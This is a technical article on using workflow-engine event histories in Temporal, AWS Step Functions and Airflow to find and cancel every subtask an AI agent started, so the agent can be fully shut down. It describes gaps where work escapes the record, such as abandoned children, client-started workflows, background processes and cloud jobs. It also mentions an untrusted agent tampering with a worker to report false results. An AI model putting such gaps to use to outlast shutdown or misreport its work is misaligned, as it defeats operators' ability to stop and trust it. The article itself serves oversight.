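# Using a workflow engine's event history to list and cancel an AI agent's subtasks

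## Why stopping an agent requires a record of what it started

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and some tools, then repeatedly lets the model choose an action, carries it out, and returns the result to the model. Some actions, such as a web search, finish at once. Others start more work. For example, the agent may hand part of the job to a second agent, submit a large calculation to a cloud service, or schedule a check for next week. An *outstanding subtask* is any work that the agent caused and that can still run or take effect. Stopping an agent completely means stopping all of its outstanding subtasks. Ending the agent's main process is the obvious first step, but it may not stop any of them.

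A process is one running program on one computer. Ending the process that runs an agent's loop stops the model from choosing further actions, but work the agent has already started may continue. On Linux, for example, killing a process normally leaves any other processes it launched running. A cloud service that has accepted a job runs it on its own machines, even if the program that submitted it has ended. A second agent usually has its own process. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that by the time someone stops an agent under test, it may have delegated work, scheduled a future action or launched a program that runs independently. Lu's shutdown design therefore depends on a record of what each agent started or delegated. The stop functions in agent frameworks do not remove the need for this record. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks and found cases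 where a tool call took effect after the caller had already seen the run reported as cancelled or timed out.

The operator therefore needs a list of what the agent started. Most software leaves records that could be used to build one, such as log files, cloud bills, or traces (timed records that instrumented programs emit about a request). But a program runs just as well when an entry is missing from its log, so nobody may notice the gap until they need the entry. Workflow engines keep a more reliable record because they cannot restart a crashed job without it.

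### What a workflow engine stores

A *workflow engine* is a service that stores the progress of long-running jobs and hands out their steps, so that a job continues after a crash, which engineers call *durable execution*. Temporal is an open-source workflow engine. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Temporal and Durable Execution for AI Agents* (2026), the technology behind it originated at Uber more than a decade ago, and developers now run AI agents on it.

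Agents need such a service because much of their work is waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and then waits three weeks for the goods. The agent's process may well restart during those three weeks, and a program that kept its progress only in memory would then lose its record of whether it had ordered anything.

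Temporal has three parts that communicate over a network. The server keeps the records and the task queues but doesn't run the user's code. That code runs in processes called *workers*. The client is a library that other programs use to send the server requests, such as to start a job, cancel it or fetch its result.

A *workflow* is one running job whose progress the engine stores. Its code can use ordinary loops and conditions, but each step that interacts with the outside world, such as a model call or a tool call, goes in a separate function called an *activity*. The engine keeps an *event history* for each workflow, which is an ordered, append-only list of events.

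When the stock agent's code reaches the line that asks a supplier for a quote, the worker sends the server a command to schedule an activity instead of contacting the supplier immediately. The server appends an event to the history and puts a task on a queue. A worker, possibly a different one, takes the task, contacts the supplier and returns the price, which the server also appends to the history. Similarly, if the code has to wait two days before reminding the manager, the worker requests a *timer*, which the server stores. Temporal's *Timers* explains that a workflow can sleep for months, and that if the worker or the server is down when the time comes, the code continues once both are back. A timer can therefore be an outstanding subtask even when no process is running for it, so a list of running processes would not show it.

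Now suppose the worker's machine fails while the agent waits for the goods. A second worker fetches the event history and runs the workflow code again from the first line. When the code reaches the request for quotes, the worker finds a completed activity in the history and returns the recorded price without contacting the supplier. It does the same for every finished step until it reaches the end of the history, and the workflow then continues from where it was before the failure. This process is called *replay*. Mistral AI's *Events*, which documents the company's own workflow product, describes much the same process as Temporal's.

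Replay works only if the code issues the same commands in the same order as before, because the engine matches each recorded call by its position in the sequence. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes this requirement for Temporal and two similar engines, DBOS and Restate, and adds that an engine cannot check a programmer's claim that changed code is still compatible. A language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, and the code would then take a different path. The model call therefore belongs in an activity, so that the engine records the answer once and reuses it during replay.

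### State computed from a list of events

These engines use an older idea called *event sourcing*. Martin Fowler's essay *Event Sourcing* (2005) introduces it with a program that tracks ships. A simple version stores each ship's current port and overwrites it when the ship moves. An event-sourced version stores the movements: the King Roy leaves San Francisco, the Prince Trevor arrives at Los Angeles, the King Roy arrives in Hong Kong. To find the King Roy, the program goes through the list.

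Fowler considers knowing where the ships have been a small gain, since an ordinary log would also show that. The larger gain comes from the rule that every change to the program's state must go through an event. One can then discard the current state and recompute it from the events, or stop partway through the list to see the state at an earlier date. The rule also makes the list worth trusting. The program's maintainers have every reason to prevent missing events, because a missing event makes the rebuilt state wrong, while a line missing from an ordinary log doesn't affect the state.

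Replaying events can cause problems in outside systems, which cannot distinguish a replay from the original run. If replaying an event sends a payment instruction, the bank will pay twice. If an event on 5 December involved looking up an exchange rate, a replay on 20 December will fetch the wrong rate. Fowler suggests putting a gateway in front of each outside system. The gateway holds back outgoing messages during a replay and can store the answers to earlier queries. In a workflow engine, activities do roughly the same job. Completed activities do not run again during a replay, and the engine reads their results from the history.

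*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) classifies Temporal's recovery as event sourcing and compares it with engines that hold their state in other forms. DBOS keeps its state in a database, AWS Step Functions works from a state machine that the developer declares, and Azure Durable Functions replays special code called orchestrator functions. Event histories are a common feature, though. Amazon's Simple Workflow Service (SWF) also keeps one, which AWS's *Workflow history in Amazon SWF* describes as a complete and consistent record of every event since the workflow began.

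Some developers want to go further and build the whole agent on such a log. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) criticizes the usual design, in which the log is a by-product of the agent's computation. Nakajima's runtime, ActiveGraph, computes the agent's working state from the log, and an event can carry a pointer to the event that triggered it. In a demonstration run of 671 events, a reader can trace a sentence in the final memo back to the model call that produced it. Nakajima does not claim that this design makes agents better at their tasks. The pointers are useful for stopping an agent because a shutdown list mostly needs a record of what caused what, which workflow engines already store in a coarser form.

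### Recovery and shutdown need different things from the record

According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, the history lets a workflow recover from a crash and serves as an audit log for debugging. To recover a workflow, the engine needs whatever the workflow's code needs to continue, while an operator stopping an agent needs to know everything that can still run because of it. The history is useful for both because these needs overlap a lot, and the engine records an event whenever workflow code has it run an activity, set a timer or start another workflow. But in several cases, a record that is sufficient for recovery can still miss a subtask the operator needs to stop.

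One gap in the event history is what happens inside an activity, since replay needs only the activity's result. If a tool call launches a program in the background and returns "ok", the history can be complete for the engine's purposes without mentioning the program. But the operator needs to know about the program, and the "ok" doesn't identify it.

The history is also incomplete for activities that have not finished. While an activity runs in Temporal, the history shows only that it was scheduled, because the start event is added together with the end event. From the history alone, an operator cannot tell an activity that is waiting in a queue from one that is halfway through sending an email. The engine also cannot directly detect that an activity has been lost. As Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains, it relies on a time limit and retries the activity once the limit has passed, if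 the retry settings allow. This works for recovery, since a retry can supply the missing result whether the first attempt died or was slow. But an operator shutting down the agent needs to know which happened, because a slow attempt may still be running.

An event history covers one workflow, and a worker can replay that workflow without looking at any other. An agent that delegates may be spread over dozens of workflows, so an operator who wants to stop it has to find and combine all their histories.

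Killing a worker process may not stop an agent for long. Workers hold no permanent state, so a workflow that loses its worker can continue on another, and Temporal advertises that this happens automatically after a crash. The engine treats a killed worker as a crashed one, so if another worker serves the same queue, the agent will soon be running again. To stop a workflow, the operator has to cancel or terminate it through the engine. A *cancellation request* asks a workflow or activity to stop, and its code may handle, delay or ignore the request. *Termination* closes the workflow at the engine and gives its code no chance to react.

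### A running example

Suppose someone asks an agent running on Temporal to write a market study. The agent's main loop is the root workflow, R. R has passed parts of the study to three *child workflows*, A, B and C. A child workflow is one that another workflow starts through the engine, which records the parent in the first event of the child's history, as Temporal's events reference shows. A has divided its part between two children of its own, A1 and A2. A1, A2, B and C each have one pending activity, and R has set a timer to continue the next morning. A *task tree* consists of a root workflow, all its recorded descendants, and their activities and timers.

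R started C with the parent close policy "abandon". Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* defines this setting as what happens to a child when its parent closes. Under "terminate", the default, the engine terminates the child; under "request cancel", it sends the child a cancellation request; under "abandon", it leaves the child alone. Developers have ordinary reasons to choose "abandon", and Temporal's *Child Workflows Pattern* recommends it for long-running work that a parent starts but does not wait for.

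A running activity sends the engine periodic reports called *heartbeats* and receives any cancellation notice through them. The activities in A1, A2 and C send heartbeats, but the one in B does not.

Three more pieces of work lie outside the task tree. The activity in A1 ran a command that left a background process, P, running on the worker's machine, and the activity in C submitted a batch job, J, to a cloud provider. P and J are work outside the engine, meaning that the agent caused them but the engine did not start them. The third is another workflow, W, which B's activity started through its own client (in Temporal's Python library, for example, an asynchronous activity can ask for a client). The engine runs W and keeps a history for it. But because the request came from a client and not from a workflow's code, W has no parent on record, and nothing in its ancestry connects it with R.

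| Workflow | Parent | Pending inside it | Started by its activity, outside the task tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | 1 timer | – |
| A | R | – | – |
| A1 | A | 1 activity, with heartbeats | background process P |
| A2 | A | 1 activity, with heartbeats | – |
| B | R | 1 activity, no heartbeats | workflow W |
| C (policy "abandon") | R | 1 activity, with heartbeats | cloud batch job J |
| **Count** | **6 workflows** | **4 activities, 1 timer** | **3 items** |

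The task tree has 11 recorded items, and W, P and J bring the total to 14. W counts as one item, no matter what may be pending inside it.

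## How Temporal records a task before running it

R's code can start timers, activities and child workflows only by sending a request to the server, which stores each request as an event before acting on it. This order makes the history useful for shutting an agent down. However, a few kinds of work don't follow this order, and some entries in the history are only as reliable as the worker that sent them.

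### From a line of code to a running task

Suppose R's code reaches a line that runs an activity called "plan study", which asks the model to divide the market study into parts. A worker is running this code because it took a *workflow task* from a queue, which is the server's request to run workflow code until it has to wait for something. The line then leads to a running activity as follows:

1. Temporal's library on the worker turns the call into a *command*, a request to the server, and adds it to a list. The command here is ScheduleActivityTask. The activity does not start yet.
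2. When R's code cannot continue without the plan, the worker reports the workflow task as complete and sends the server the list of commands.
3. The server appends an event saying that the workflow task is complete, followed by an event for each command. For this command, Temporal specifies the event ActivityTaskScheduled, which holds the activity's name, input and time limits.
4. The server puts an activity task on a queue.
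5. A worker that polls the queue receives the task and runs the function.
6. The worker sends back the result. The server appends it to the history and schedules a new workflow task, so that R's code can continue with the plan.

Steps 3 and 4 change a record and a queue, and a crash between the steps could leave the two inconsistent. Temporal's *Designing a Workflow Engine*, a summary of a 2021 conference talk, describes the problem with each order. If the engine updates the queue first, a fast worker may finish the task before the record of it exists. If the engine updates the record first and the queue update fails, the record shows an outstanding task that no worker will receive.

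Temporal avoids both problems by dividing its database into partitions. Each partition holds the state of some workflows and its own small queue, so the server can write the new state and the new task in one transaction, which succeeds or fails as a whole. A background thread then moves the task to the queue that workers poll. If the move fails halfway, the thread repeats it, and another part of the system removes any duplicates. A worker therefore cannot receive a task before the server has committed its record.

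### A sample history

The table shows R's history up to the point where R is waiting for the next morning. R has only one child here, A, to keep the table short.

| No. | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WorkflowExecutionStarted | workflow ID R, no parent |
| 2–4 | WorkflowTaskScheduled, WorkflowTaskStarted, WorkflowTaskCompleted | a worker runs R's code and returns one command |
| 5 | ActivityTaskScheduled | activity "plan study" and its input; command came with event 4 |
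| 6 | ActivityTaskStarted | refers to event 5; worker's identity, attempt 1 |
| 7 | ActivityTaskCompleted | refers to events 5 and 6; the plan |
| 8–10 | the same three workflow task events | a worker runs R's code and returns two commands |
| 11 | StartChildWorkflowExecutionInitiated | workflow ID A, parent close policy "terminate"; command came with event 10 |
| 12 | TimerStarted | fires after 16 hours; command came with event 10 |
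| 13 | ChildWorkflowExecutionStarted | refers to event 11; A's workflow ID and run ID |
| 14–16 | the same three workflow task events | a worker runs R's code, which has no new commands |

Later events refer to earlier ones by number, so a reader can pair them. Event 7 closes the activity from event 5. The child from event 11 has started but has no closing event, and event 12 has no matching TimerFired or TimerCanceled. So R is still waiting for A and the timer.

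### The fields that record ancestry

Temporal's events reference lists three fields in a child's first event that identify its parent. In A's history, `parent_workflow_execution` holds R's workflow ID, which can stay the same across runs, and its run ID, which identifies a single run. The `parent_workflow_namespace` field names the section of the Temporal service in which R runs, and `parent_initiated_event_id` holds 11. Both histories contain the link between R and A, so an operator can check one against the other.

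The event numbers also show when R's code requested A. Event 11 refers to event 10, which records the end of the workflow task in which the code issued the command. Event 11 does not refer to the model's plan in event 7, although that plan is presumably why R started A. One has to read the workflow's code alongside its history to learn which of the model's answers led to which subtask.

Finding the root of a tree may take several lookups. The reference's table for the first event lists no field for the root workflow, but the table covers only the attributes readers are most likely to need, so one may exist. Either way, an operator can find the root by following the parent fields from A1 to A, and then to R, which has no parent.

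Every event can also carry `links` to related items, such as the workflow or cross-namespace call that started a workflow. The first event also has an `identity` field, which names the client that requested the start. This may help a little with W, which has no recorded parent, because an operator may be able to trace the identity to the worker process whose client started W. But that process may have been running activities for many workflows at the time, so the identity would not single out B.

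### What the order guarantees

An ordinary activity or a child workflow cannot run unless the server has already stored an event for it. For a child there are two such events, one in the parent's history and one at the start of its own. This holds because workers get these tasks only from the server, and the server commits the event and the task together. It applies only to work that workflow code starts through Temporal's commands. If R's code opened a network connection directly, which would break the rules for replay, the server would receive no command and store no event. (A standalone activity, which a client starts without a workflow, has no parent history to appear in.)

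An ActivityTaskScheduled event does not prove that the activity ran, because the activity may have waited in its queue until its time limit passed without any worker taking it. A list built from these events may therefore include work that never began, so the operator will have to do some checking. But it will not omit an ordinary activity that did begin, which would be a worse error for someone trying to stop an agent.

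### Local activities run first and leave a record afterwards

The main exception is the *local activity*, which Temporal's *Local Activity* describes as an activity that runs in the same worker process as the workflow code. The worker places it in a queue in its own memory instead of one of the server's queues, runs it immediately, and gives the result to the workflow. When the current workflow task ends, the worker sends the result to the server, which stores it in an event called MarkerRecorded. This saves a round trip over the network, but until the server stores that event, the only record of the activity is in the worker's memory.

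Suppose an agent's tool for posting messages runs as a local activity. The worker posts a message, and its machine fails before the workflow task ends. The message is public, but the history has no record of it. A second worker then repeats the workflow task and posts the message again. Setting the maximum number of attempts to one does not prevent this, because that limit covers only attempts within one workflow task, and the server is retrying the whole task.

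A local activity can also run for longer than the workflow task limit, which is 10 seconds by default. When a local activity has used about 80% of the limit, the worker completes the current workflow task and requests another, and it can repeat this for as long as the activity runs. In a forum thread, *WorkflowTaskScheduled, Started, Completed loop of 8 seconds*, a user describes a history that filled up with these three events until the workflow timed out. The reply explains that a local activity was stuck. The repeated events show that a local activity is running but don't identify it.

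Local activities also delay other parts of the record. The worker holds back the workflow's other commands until the local activity ends or the next workflow task begins. The workflow does not process signals (messages to a running workflow) or other external events until the activity finishes. A cancellation request is an external event, so it presumably has to wait too.

The Go, Java and PHP libraries have a similar feature called a *side effect*, which runs a short piece of code and records the result in the history. Temporal warns that a side effect may run more than once if it fails. The feature is meant for jobs like generating a random identifier, but a developer could misuse it for a tool call.

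Temporal recommends ordinary activities for network requests, database operations and calls to outside services, which make up most of what an agent's tools do. An operator can check whether the developers followed this advice by searching a history for markers, but the server stores markers without interpreting them, and each library uses its own names for them.

### What is running now

The server writes an ordinary activity's start event late, so event 6 in the sample entered the history only together with event 7. Until an activity closes, the server keeps track of whether a worker has picked it up in the *mutable state*, Temporal's term for a continually updated record of the workflow's current state. According to Temporal's *Workflow Execution Limits*, each activity in progress has an entry there. To find out which of R's activities a worker has picked up, an operator has to request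 the workflow's current state from the server.

Retries make the difference larger. If the activity in A2 fails twice and succeeds on its third attempt, the history gets one scheduled event, one started event and one completed event. The started event records the attempt number, 3, and the failure of the second attempt. The only trace of the first attempt is the attempt number. But each failed attempt may have done something before it failed, such as placing an order.

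Temporal's documentation is inconsistent on this point. According to its fifteen-step overview of a workflow's life, the server appends the started event when it hands out the task, and may append another scheduled event for a retry. According to the two pages specifically about events, which are the better guide, the started event comes later than that.

Heartbeats do not appear in the history either. An activity can attach details to a heartbeat, such as how many files it has processed, and Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* explains that the server keeps these details so that a later attempt can resume from them. But the history looks the same whether an activity sends heartbeats, as the one in A2 does, or sends none, like B's. Only the scheduled event's `heartbeat_timeout` field, which sets the longest time the server will wait between heartbeats, may suggest that the developer expected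 them.

### Why a parent waits for its child to start

Temporal starts a child workflow in two steps, shown as events 11 and 13 in the sample. Event 11 records R's request to start A. Event 13, ChildWorkflowExecutionStarted, records that A exists and has a run ID. If R completed right after event 11, A would never run, so the Java edition of Temporal's *Child Workflows* tells developers to wait for the second event before they let the parent finish.

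This matters most for children like C, which a parent starts with the policy "abandon" and does not wait for. A developer may reasonably write code that starts C and returns, and then find that C never ran. In Java, the code has to wait for the event explicitly. According to the TypeScript edition of Temporal's *Child Workflows*, the usual call for starting a child already waits for the event, but the child can still fail to run if the code that starts it is handling a signal while the main function returns.

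An operator reading a closed parent's history should not count every StartChildWorkflowExecutionInitiated event as a child that ran. If StartChildWorkflowExecutionFailed follows, the server could not start the child, usually because a workflow with the same ID already existed. That workflow may be running and may be doing similar work, but this request did not start it.

Temporal also stops adding events about children to a parent's history once the parent closes. In *The status of the child WF of the parent WF*, a thread on Temporal's forum, a user reports that a child finished after its parent had closed, but the parent's page still showed the child as running. Likewise, if R closes while C is still running, R's history will never show how C ended, so the operator has to look at C's own history.

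### Limits on size, and starting again with an empty history

Temporal's *Long-Running Workflows* explains that the size of a history is limited because a worker has to load and replay it whenever the worker takes over a workflow it has no copy of in memory. The server logs a warning at 10,240 events or 10 MB and terminates the workflow if the history exceeds 51,200 events or 50 MB. It also terminates a workflow that has received more than 10,000 signals or 2,000 updates (requests that the workflow handles and answers). Organisations that run their own server can change the limits on event count and size.

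An agent can reach these limits. In the sample history, one activity and the workflow task that follows it take six events, 5 to 10. An agent that makes one model call and one tool call per turn, one after the other, would use twelve events per turn and reach the event limit after about 4,270 turns. It may reach the size limit sooner, since the history stores each activity's input. If the agent passes a 100 KB conversation to every model call, about 500 calls will fill 50 MB.

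Reaching the limit is also a bad way for an agent to stop, because the server terminates the workflow before its code can clean up, and any children with the "abandon" policy keep running.

Developers avoid the limit with *continue-as-new*, which closes a workflow's current run and starts another with an empty history. Temporal's *Continue-As-New* explains that the new run has the same workflow ID but a different run ID, and that the code passes any state it needs as arguments. The server closes the old run and creates the new one in a single transaction. It can also set a field in the WorkflowTaskStarted event to suggest when to continue-as-new.

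According to Temporal's *Child Workflows*, children do not carry over to the new run when a parent continues as new. The old run has closed, so each child's parent close policy applies. If R continued as new while its children were running, the server would terminate A and B, which have the default policy, and leave C running. C's first event would still list R's old run as its parent, but R's new history would contain no record of C, so an operator who read only that history would miss it.

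Long-running agents may well end up in this situation, because developers who want children to survive a continue-as-new have to abandon them. A reply in another forum thread, *ContinueAsNew and workflow child handles*, recommends a sample program that does this and has each child signal the parent when it finishes. The parent then has to keep its own list of children and pass it to the next run. That list is ordinary program data, so the server won't detect an entry that the code drops.

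A child workflow can also continue as new, but the parent's history does not show this because the server presents the child's whole series of runs to the parent as one workflow. Suppose A has continued as new three times and its fourth run is still in progress. Event 13 in R's history gives the ID of A's first run, which has closed, so an operator who looks up that ID may wrongly conclude that A has finished.

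The type of the closing event helps avoid this mistake. A run that continued as new ends with WorkflowExecutionContinuedAsNew, whose `new_execution_run_id` field identifies the next run. The closing events of runs that completed, failed or timed out can have the same field, because a schedule or retry policy may have started another run. In a run's first event, `continued_execution_run_id` identifies the previous run and `first_execution_run_id` identifies the first run in the series. Finding all the abandoned children of a long-lived agent requires searching its earlier runs, which is possible only while the server retains them.

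An operator can also *reset* a workflow, for example to recover from a bug. The server terminates the current run and creates a new one, copying the old run's history up to a chosen point. If the agent placed an order after that point, the supplier still has the order, but it appears only in the terminated run's history and not in the new run's.

By default, one workflow can also have at most 2,000 pending activities and 2,000 pending children. If a command would exceed either limit, the workflow task fails and the server retries the task. Temporal advises against giving one parent more than 1,000 children, because each child adds events to the parent's history. A very large agent therefore has to spread its work over several levels of children, so an operator who looks only one level below the root may miss some of it.

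### Calls to another namespace

A *namespace* is a separate section of a Temporal service, and an organisation might give each team its own. A child workflow runs in the same namespace as its parent. A workflow can use work that another team runs in a different namespace by calling a *Nexus operation*, which that team offers through a named endpoint.

Suppose A2 asks a pricing team's namespace for a forecast. The server appends NexusOperationScheduled to A2's history, with the endpoint and operation names. If the pricing team's code starts a workflow to do the job, the server then appends NexusOperationStarted, which holds a token that A2 can use to cancel the operation. If the code answers at once, the server records the result without a NexusOperationStarted event.

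The pricing workflow is not a child of A2, so its parent fields are empty and no parent close policy applies to it. The `links` field can connect it to the operation that started it, and its first event can list a callback that the server uses to notify A2's side when the workflow closes. An operator who follows only parent fields would miss the pricing workflow, so they need to check A2's history for Nexus events as well as child workflow events.

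One workflow can also serve several Nexus callers, since Temporal allows up to 32 callbacks per workflow by default. The pricing workflow might be preparing the same forecast for another agent or a person, who would also lose it if the workflow were cancelled. A Nexus operation doesn't have to run on Temporal behind the endpoint, so there may be no second event history to read.

### What the server witnessed and what a worker reported

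Some entries in the history record the server's own actions, such as storing a request or handing out a task (*witnessed*), and others record results that a worker sent to the server (*reported*). The table sorts some common events into these two groups.

| Event | What the server witnessed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| ActivityTaskScheduled | it received the command and stored it | whether any worker took the task |
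| ActivityTaskStarted | it handed the task to a worker | when the worker began, and what it did |
| ActivityTaskCompleted | a worker sent a result | whether the result is true and complete |
| ActivityTaskTimedOut | a time limit passed | whether the code is still running |
| ActivityTaskCanceled | a worker confirmed the cancellation | whether everything the activity started has stopped |
| MarkerRecorded | a worker sent some data | everything in the data |
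| TimerFired | the time passed | nothing about the timer itself |
| WorkflowExecutionTerminated | it closed the workflow | whether the workflow's activities have stopped |

For example, if the activity in C returns "submitted" for the cloud batch job J, the server stores that word in an ActivityTaskCompleted event. The event is good evidence that a worker sent the word at about that time. Finding out whether J exists and is still running requires checking with the cloud provider.

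An activity attempt may still be running after it times out. According to Temporal, the activity receives notice of the timeout through its next heartbeat. B's activity sends no heartbeats, so it could keep running long after the history shows it as timed out. It could also keep running after the server closes the workflow, because that notice is also delivered through heartbeats.

The distinction matters more if the operator distrusts the agent. An agent with a tool for running commands on the worker's machine might be able to interfere with the worker and make it report false results. It could not use the worker to remove the ActivityTaskScheduled event for the tool call, because the server stored the event before the call began. The history would still accurately list the activities that the workflow requested, but its accounts of what they did would be unreliable.

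The `identity` field in the history contains whatever name a client or worker supplies. Temporal has a separate feature, Principal Attribution, in which the server records the authenticated user or service behind an event, and client code cannot forge this entry. It could show which service account started W. The feature is off by default. Customers of Temporal's cloud service have to ask for it, and those who run their own server have to change a setting and make sure their login system supplies the name.

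## How Step Functions, Airflow and other engines record ancestry

In Temporal, the server records the link between a parent and its child, and a developer cannot leave it out. In AWS Step Functions, most child executions have no pointer to their parent unless the developer adds one. In Apache Airflow, a retry can delete a task's only pointer to the run it started.

### The execution history in Step Functions

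Step Functions is Amazon's hosted workflow engine. A developer describes a job as a *state machine*, a set of named steps (states) with rules for moving between them. Each run of the state machine is an *execution*. AWS's servers apply the rules, so there is no workflow code for a worker to replay. In an agent, one state might call the model, another might choose a branch based on the answer, and the rest might run tools.

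The Step Functions state machine definition limits what an execution can start directly, so an operator can read it to learn what kinds of subtask to look for. But it doesn't limit the code that a state runs. For example, if a state calls an AWS Lambda function, the developer's code in that function can start anything its permissions allow.

Step Functions has Standard and Express workflows, and only Standard workflows keep their history in the service. In AWS's *HistoryEvent*, each event has a number, a time and a type, and can also hold the number of the previous event. Events from parallel branches are mixed together in the list, and the previous-event numbers help a reader follow one branch.

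Suppose R is a Standard execution with a state that starts A and waits for it to finish. R's history would begin like this:

| No. | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ExecutionStarted | R's input |
| 2 | TaskStateEntered | the state "start A" |
| 3 | TaskScheduled | the request: which state machine to run, and with what input |
| 4 | TaskStarted | none of interest here |
| 5 | TaskSubmitted | AWS's response, with A's execution identifier |

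When A finishes, AWS adds TaskSucceeded with A's result, and then TaskStateExited. Until then, an operator can see from event 5 that R is waiting for A. Similarly, a Wait state produces WaitStateEntered and later WaitStateExited, so an entry without a matching exit in a running execution means a timer is still pending.

The order of events 3 to 5 suggests that AWS stores the request before acting on it, although the AWS event reference doesn't guarantee this. A's identifier arrives only with the response, so if something failed between the request and event 5, A might exist without its identifier appearing in R's history. The developer can make A easier to find by choosing its name in advance, as AWS does in a sample request, because the request in event 3 then includes the name.

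The meaning of TaskSucceeded depends on whether the parent waits. If R's state starts A without waiting for it, there is no TaskSubmitted event, and AWS adds TaskSucceeded as soon as it accepts the request. A's identifier is in that event's output. A may then run for months while R's history shows the task as a success. An operator who skips completed tasks would miss A.

### Limits on events and time

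According to AWS's *Step Functions service quotas*, a Standard execution fails when it reaches 25,000 events. This is about half of Temporal's limit. A state that calls a Lambda function normally produces five events (entering the state, scheduling, starting, success and leaving the state), and a state that chooses a branch produces two. An agent that makes one model call, one choice and one tool call per turn would therefore produce twelve events each turn and fail after about 2,080 turns.

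AWS recommends starting a new execution before the old one reaches the limit. Temporal's continue-as-new keeps the workflow ID, but a new Step Functions execution has its own identifier. An operator therefore needs the same links to follow a long-lived agent from one execution to the next as for any other child.

A Standard execution can run for up to a year. AWS deletes its history 90 days after it closes, or 30 days if the customer requests the shorter period. A parent's history can therefore disappear while its child is still running. Suppose R starts C, doesn't wait for it, and closes the same day, and C then waits six months before its next step. After 90 days AWS deletes R's history, including the event that holds C's identifier. If C has no pointer to R, Step Functions then has no record connecting them.

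A closed execution can also resume. For 14 days after an unsuccessful Standard execution ends, AWS lets customers *redrive* it, which continues it from the point where it failed and adds an ExecutionRedriven event to its history. So an operator who finds that an execution has failed should also check who can redrive it.

### Express workflows

Express workflows are for short jobs that run in large numbers, and each can run for at most five minutes. According to AWS, they don't support GetExecutionHistory, the call that returns a Standard execution's history, so the developer has to turn on logging to CloudWatch Logs, Amazon's log service, to have any record of their steps.

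Like any ordinary log, the CloudWatch log can have gaps that nobody notices. The developer can also choose a log level that records only errors. CloudWatch truncates an input or output above 248 KiB, which may remove the identifier of something a step started.

AWS also guarantees less about how often an Express workflow runs. Standard workflows never start a task more than once unless the developer has asked for retries. An asynchronous Express workflow, which the caller starts without waiting for a result, runs at least once, so AWS may run it twice. If one of its steps submits a cloud job, there may be two jobs to find.

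The five-minute limit on Express executions helps the operator, because any that are already running will end within five minutes. But anything they started elsewhere can continue. For example, an Express execution can start a Standard execution that runs for a year. The Express execution cannot wait for the result, but the Standard execution has its own full history.

### Links between a parent and a nested execution

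When one Step Functions execution starts another, AWS calls the second a *nested* execution. The parent's history automatically includes the child's identifier, as long as the parent starts the child through Step Functions' own integration. A link from the child back to the parent is optional. To create it, AWS tells developers to copy the parent's execution ID into the child's input under the name `AWS_STEP_FUNCTIONS_STARTED_BY_EXECUTION_ID`. The console then shows links between the two.

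Many developers probably don't include the field that identifies a child execution's parent. AWS's Cloud Development Kit, a library for defining cloud resources in code, has an option that adds the field, but AWS's *class StepFunctionsStartExecution (construct)* lists the option's default as false. If the field is missing and the operator has only the child, they have to search the histories of possible parents for the child's identifier.

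The field is also ordinary input, so its value is only as reliable as the code that supplies it. If R starts A with R's ID in the field, and A passes its input unchanged to A1, A1 will appear to be a child of R. For the same reason, code can use the field to record launches that the engine doesn't record. If a Lambda function in B starts the execution W through its own client, B's history shows only that the function ran. But if the developer has passed B's execution ID to the function, the function can add it to W's input, giving W a pointer to B.

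Step Functions automatically links parent and child executions in both directions when a workflow uses a *distributed map*. This state takes a list of items, such as 5,000 documents, and starts a child execution for each item or batch of items. AWS groups these children under a *Map Run*. The parent's history includes a `MapRunStarted` event with the Map Run's identifier, `mapRunArn`, which an operator can use to list the child executions. Each child's details include the same identifier, which leads back to the parent.

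A MapRunStarted event doesn't prove that any child has started. An account can have at most 1,000 open Map Runs, and AWS makes any further ones wait after this event until there is room. An operator may therefore find no children under a Map Run that later starts thousands of them.

A single Map Run can have 10,000 children running at once. AWS's default limit on history requests is a burst of 400, followed by 20 per second, so reading one page of history for each child would take about eight minutes. The children can also be Express executions, in which case their steps appear only in logs. (The ordinary map state, which AWS calls inline, avoids separate executions and records each item as a MapIterationStarted event in the parent's own history.)

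### Airflow stores current state

Apache Airflow is an open-source workflow engine that companies mostly use for data pipelines. Its developers also offer an add-on package, the Common AI Provider, with ready-made tasks for calling language models and running agents. An Airflow user writes a *DAG* (directed acyclic graph), a set of tasks and the order they must run in. Each run of a DAG is a *DAG run*, and each task within that run is a *task instance*.

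Airflow stores state in a relational database, with one row for each DAG run and one for each task instance, instead of keeping an event history like Temporal's. When a task goes from queued to running to failed, Airflow updates the `state` column in its row. If the scheduler (the process that decides which tasks are ready) crashes, a new scheduler reads the rows and continues from there without replaying anything. Airflow also writes an audit log of users' actions, but it doesn't compute the state of a run from that log.

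Airflow works like the version of Fowler's ship-tracking example that overwrites each ship's port. A query for rows in the running or queued state directly shows what is running now, but this design is much less useful for finding out what a task did before its latest attempt.

Until version 2.10, Airflow's database kept almost nothing about a task's earlier attempts. Apache Airflow's *AIP-64* (2024), the proposal that changed this, explains that a retry reset everything about the previous attempt, and that even simple facts about it were available only in the task's logs. Suppose a task's first attempt failed and left a background process running on one machine, and the second attempt ran on another machine. The task's database row would then name only the second machine, so an operator could not tell from the database where to look for the process.

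Newer versions of Airflow copy the old row into a separate table, `task_instance_history`, before they reuse it. A bug report by Chais about a rejected write to this table shows some of its columns, including the host name, user account, start and end times, and final state. Airflow now keeps more about each attempt than Temporal, whose history contains one started event for a whole series of attempts. The table also covers a *clear*, a person's request to run a finished task again. Clearing a task raises its attempt number and empties its state, and clearing a whole DAG run also raises a counter on the run's row.

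Apache Airflow's *Dag Runs* lists XComs among the data that Airflow does not preserve when a task retries or someone clears it. An XCom is a small value that a task stores for other tasks to read. If an agent's task submits a cloud job and stores the job's identifier as an XCom, a retry can remove the identifier while the job is still running.

Airflow 3.3, released in July 2026, has a better place for such identifiers. Its *task state store* keeps values for a task across retries, and Apache Airflow gives remote job identifiers as an example of what to store there. One built-in task that submits jobs to Spark, a data-processing system, already uses the store. If the task's worker dies, the retry reconnects to the existing Spark job instead of submitting another. In the running example, C's activity could store the identifier of batch job J in the same way.

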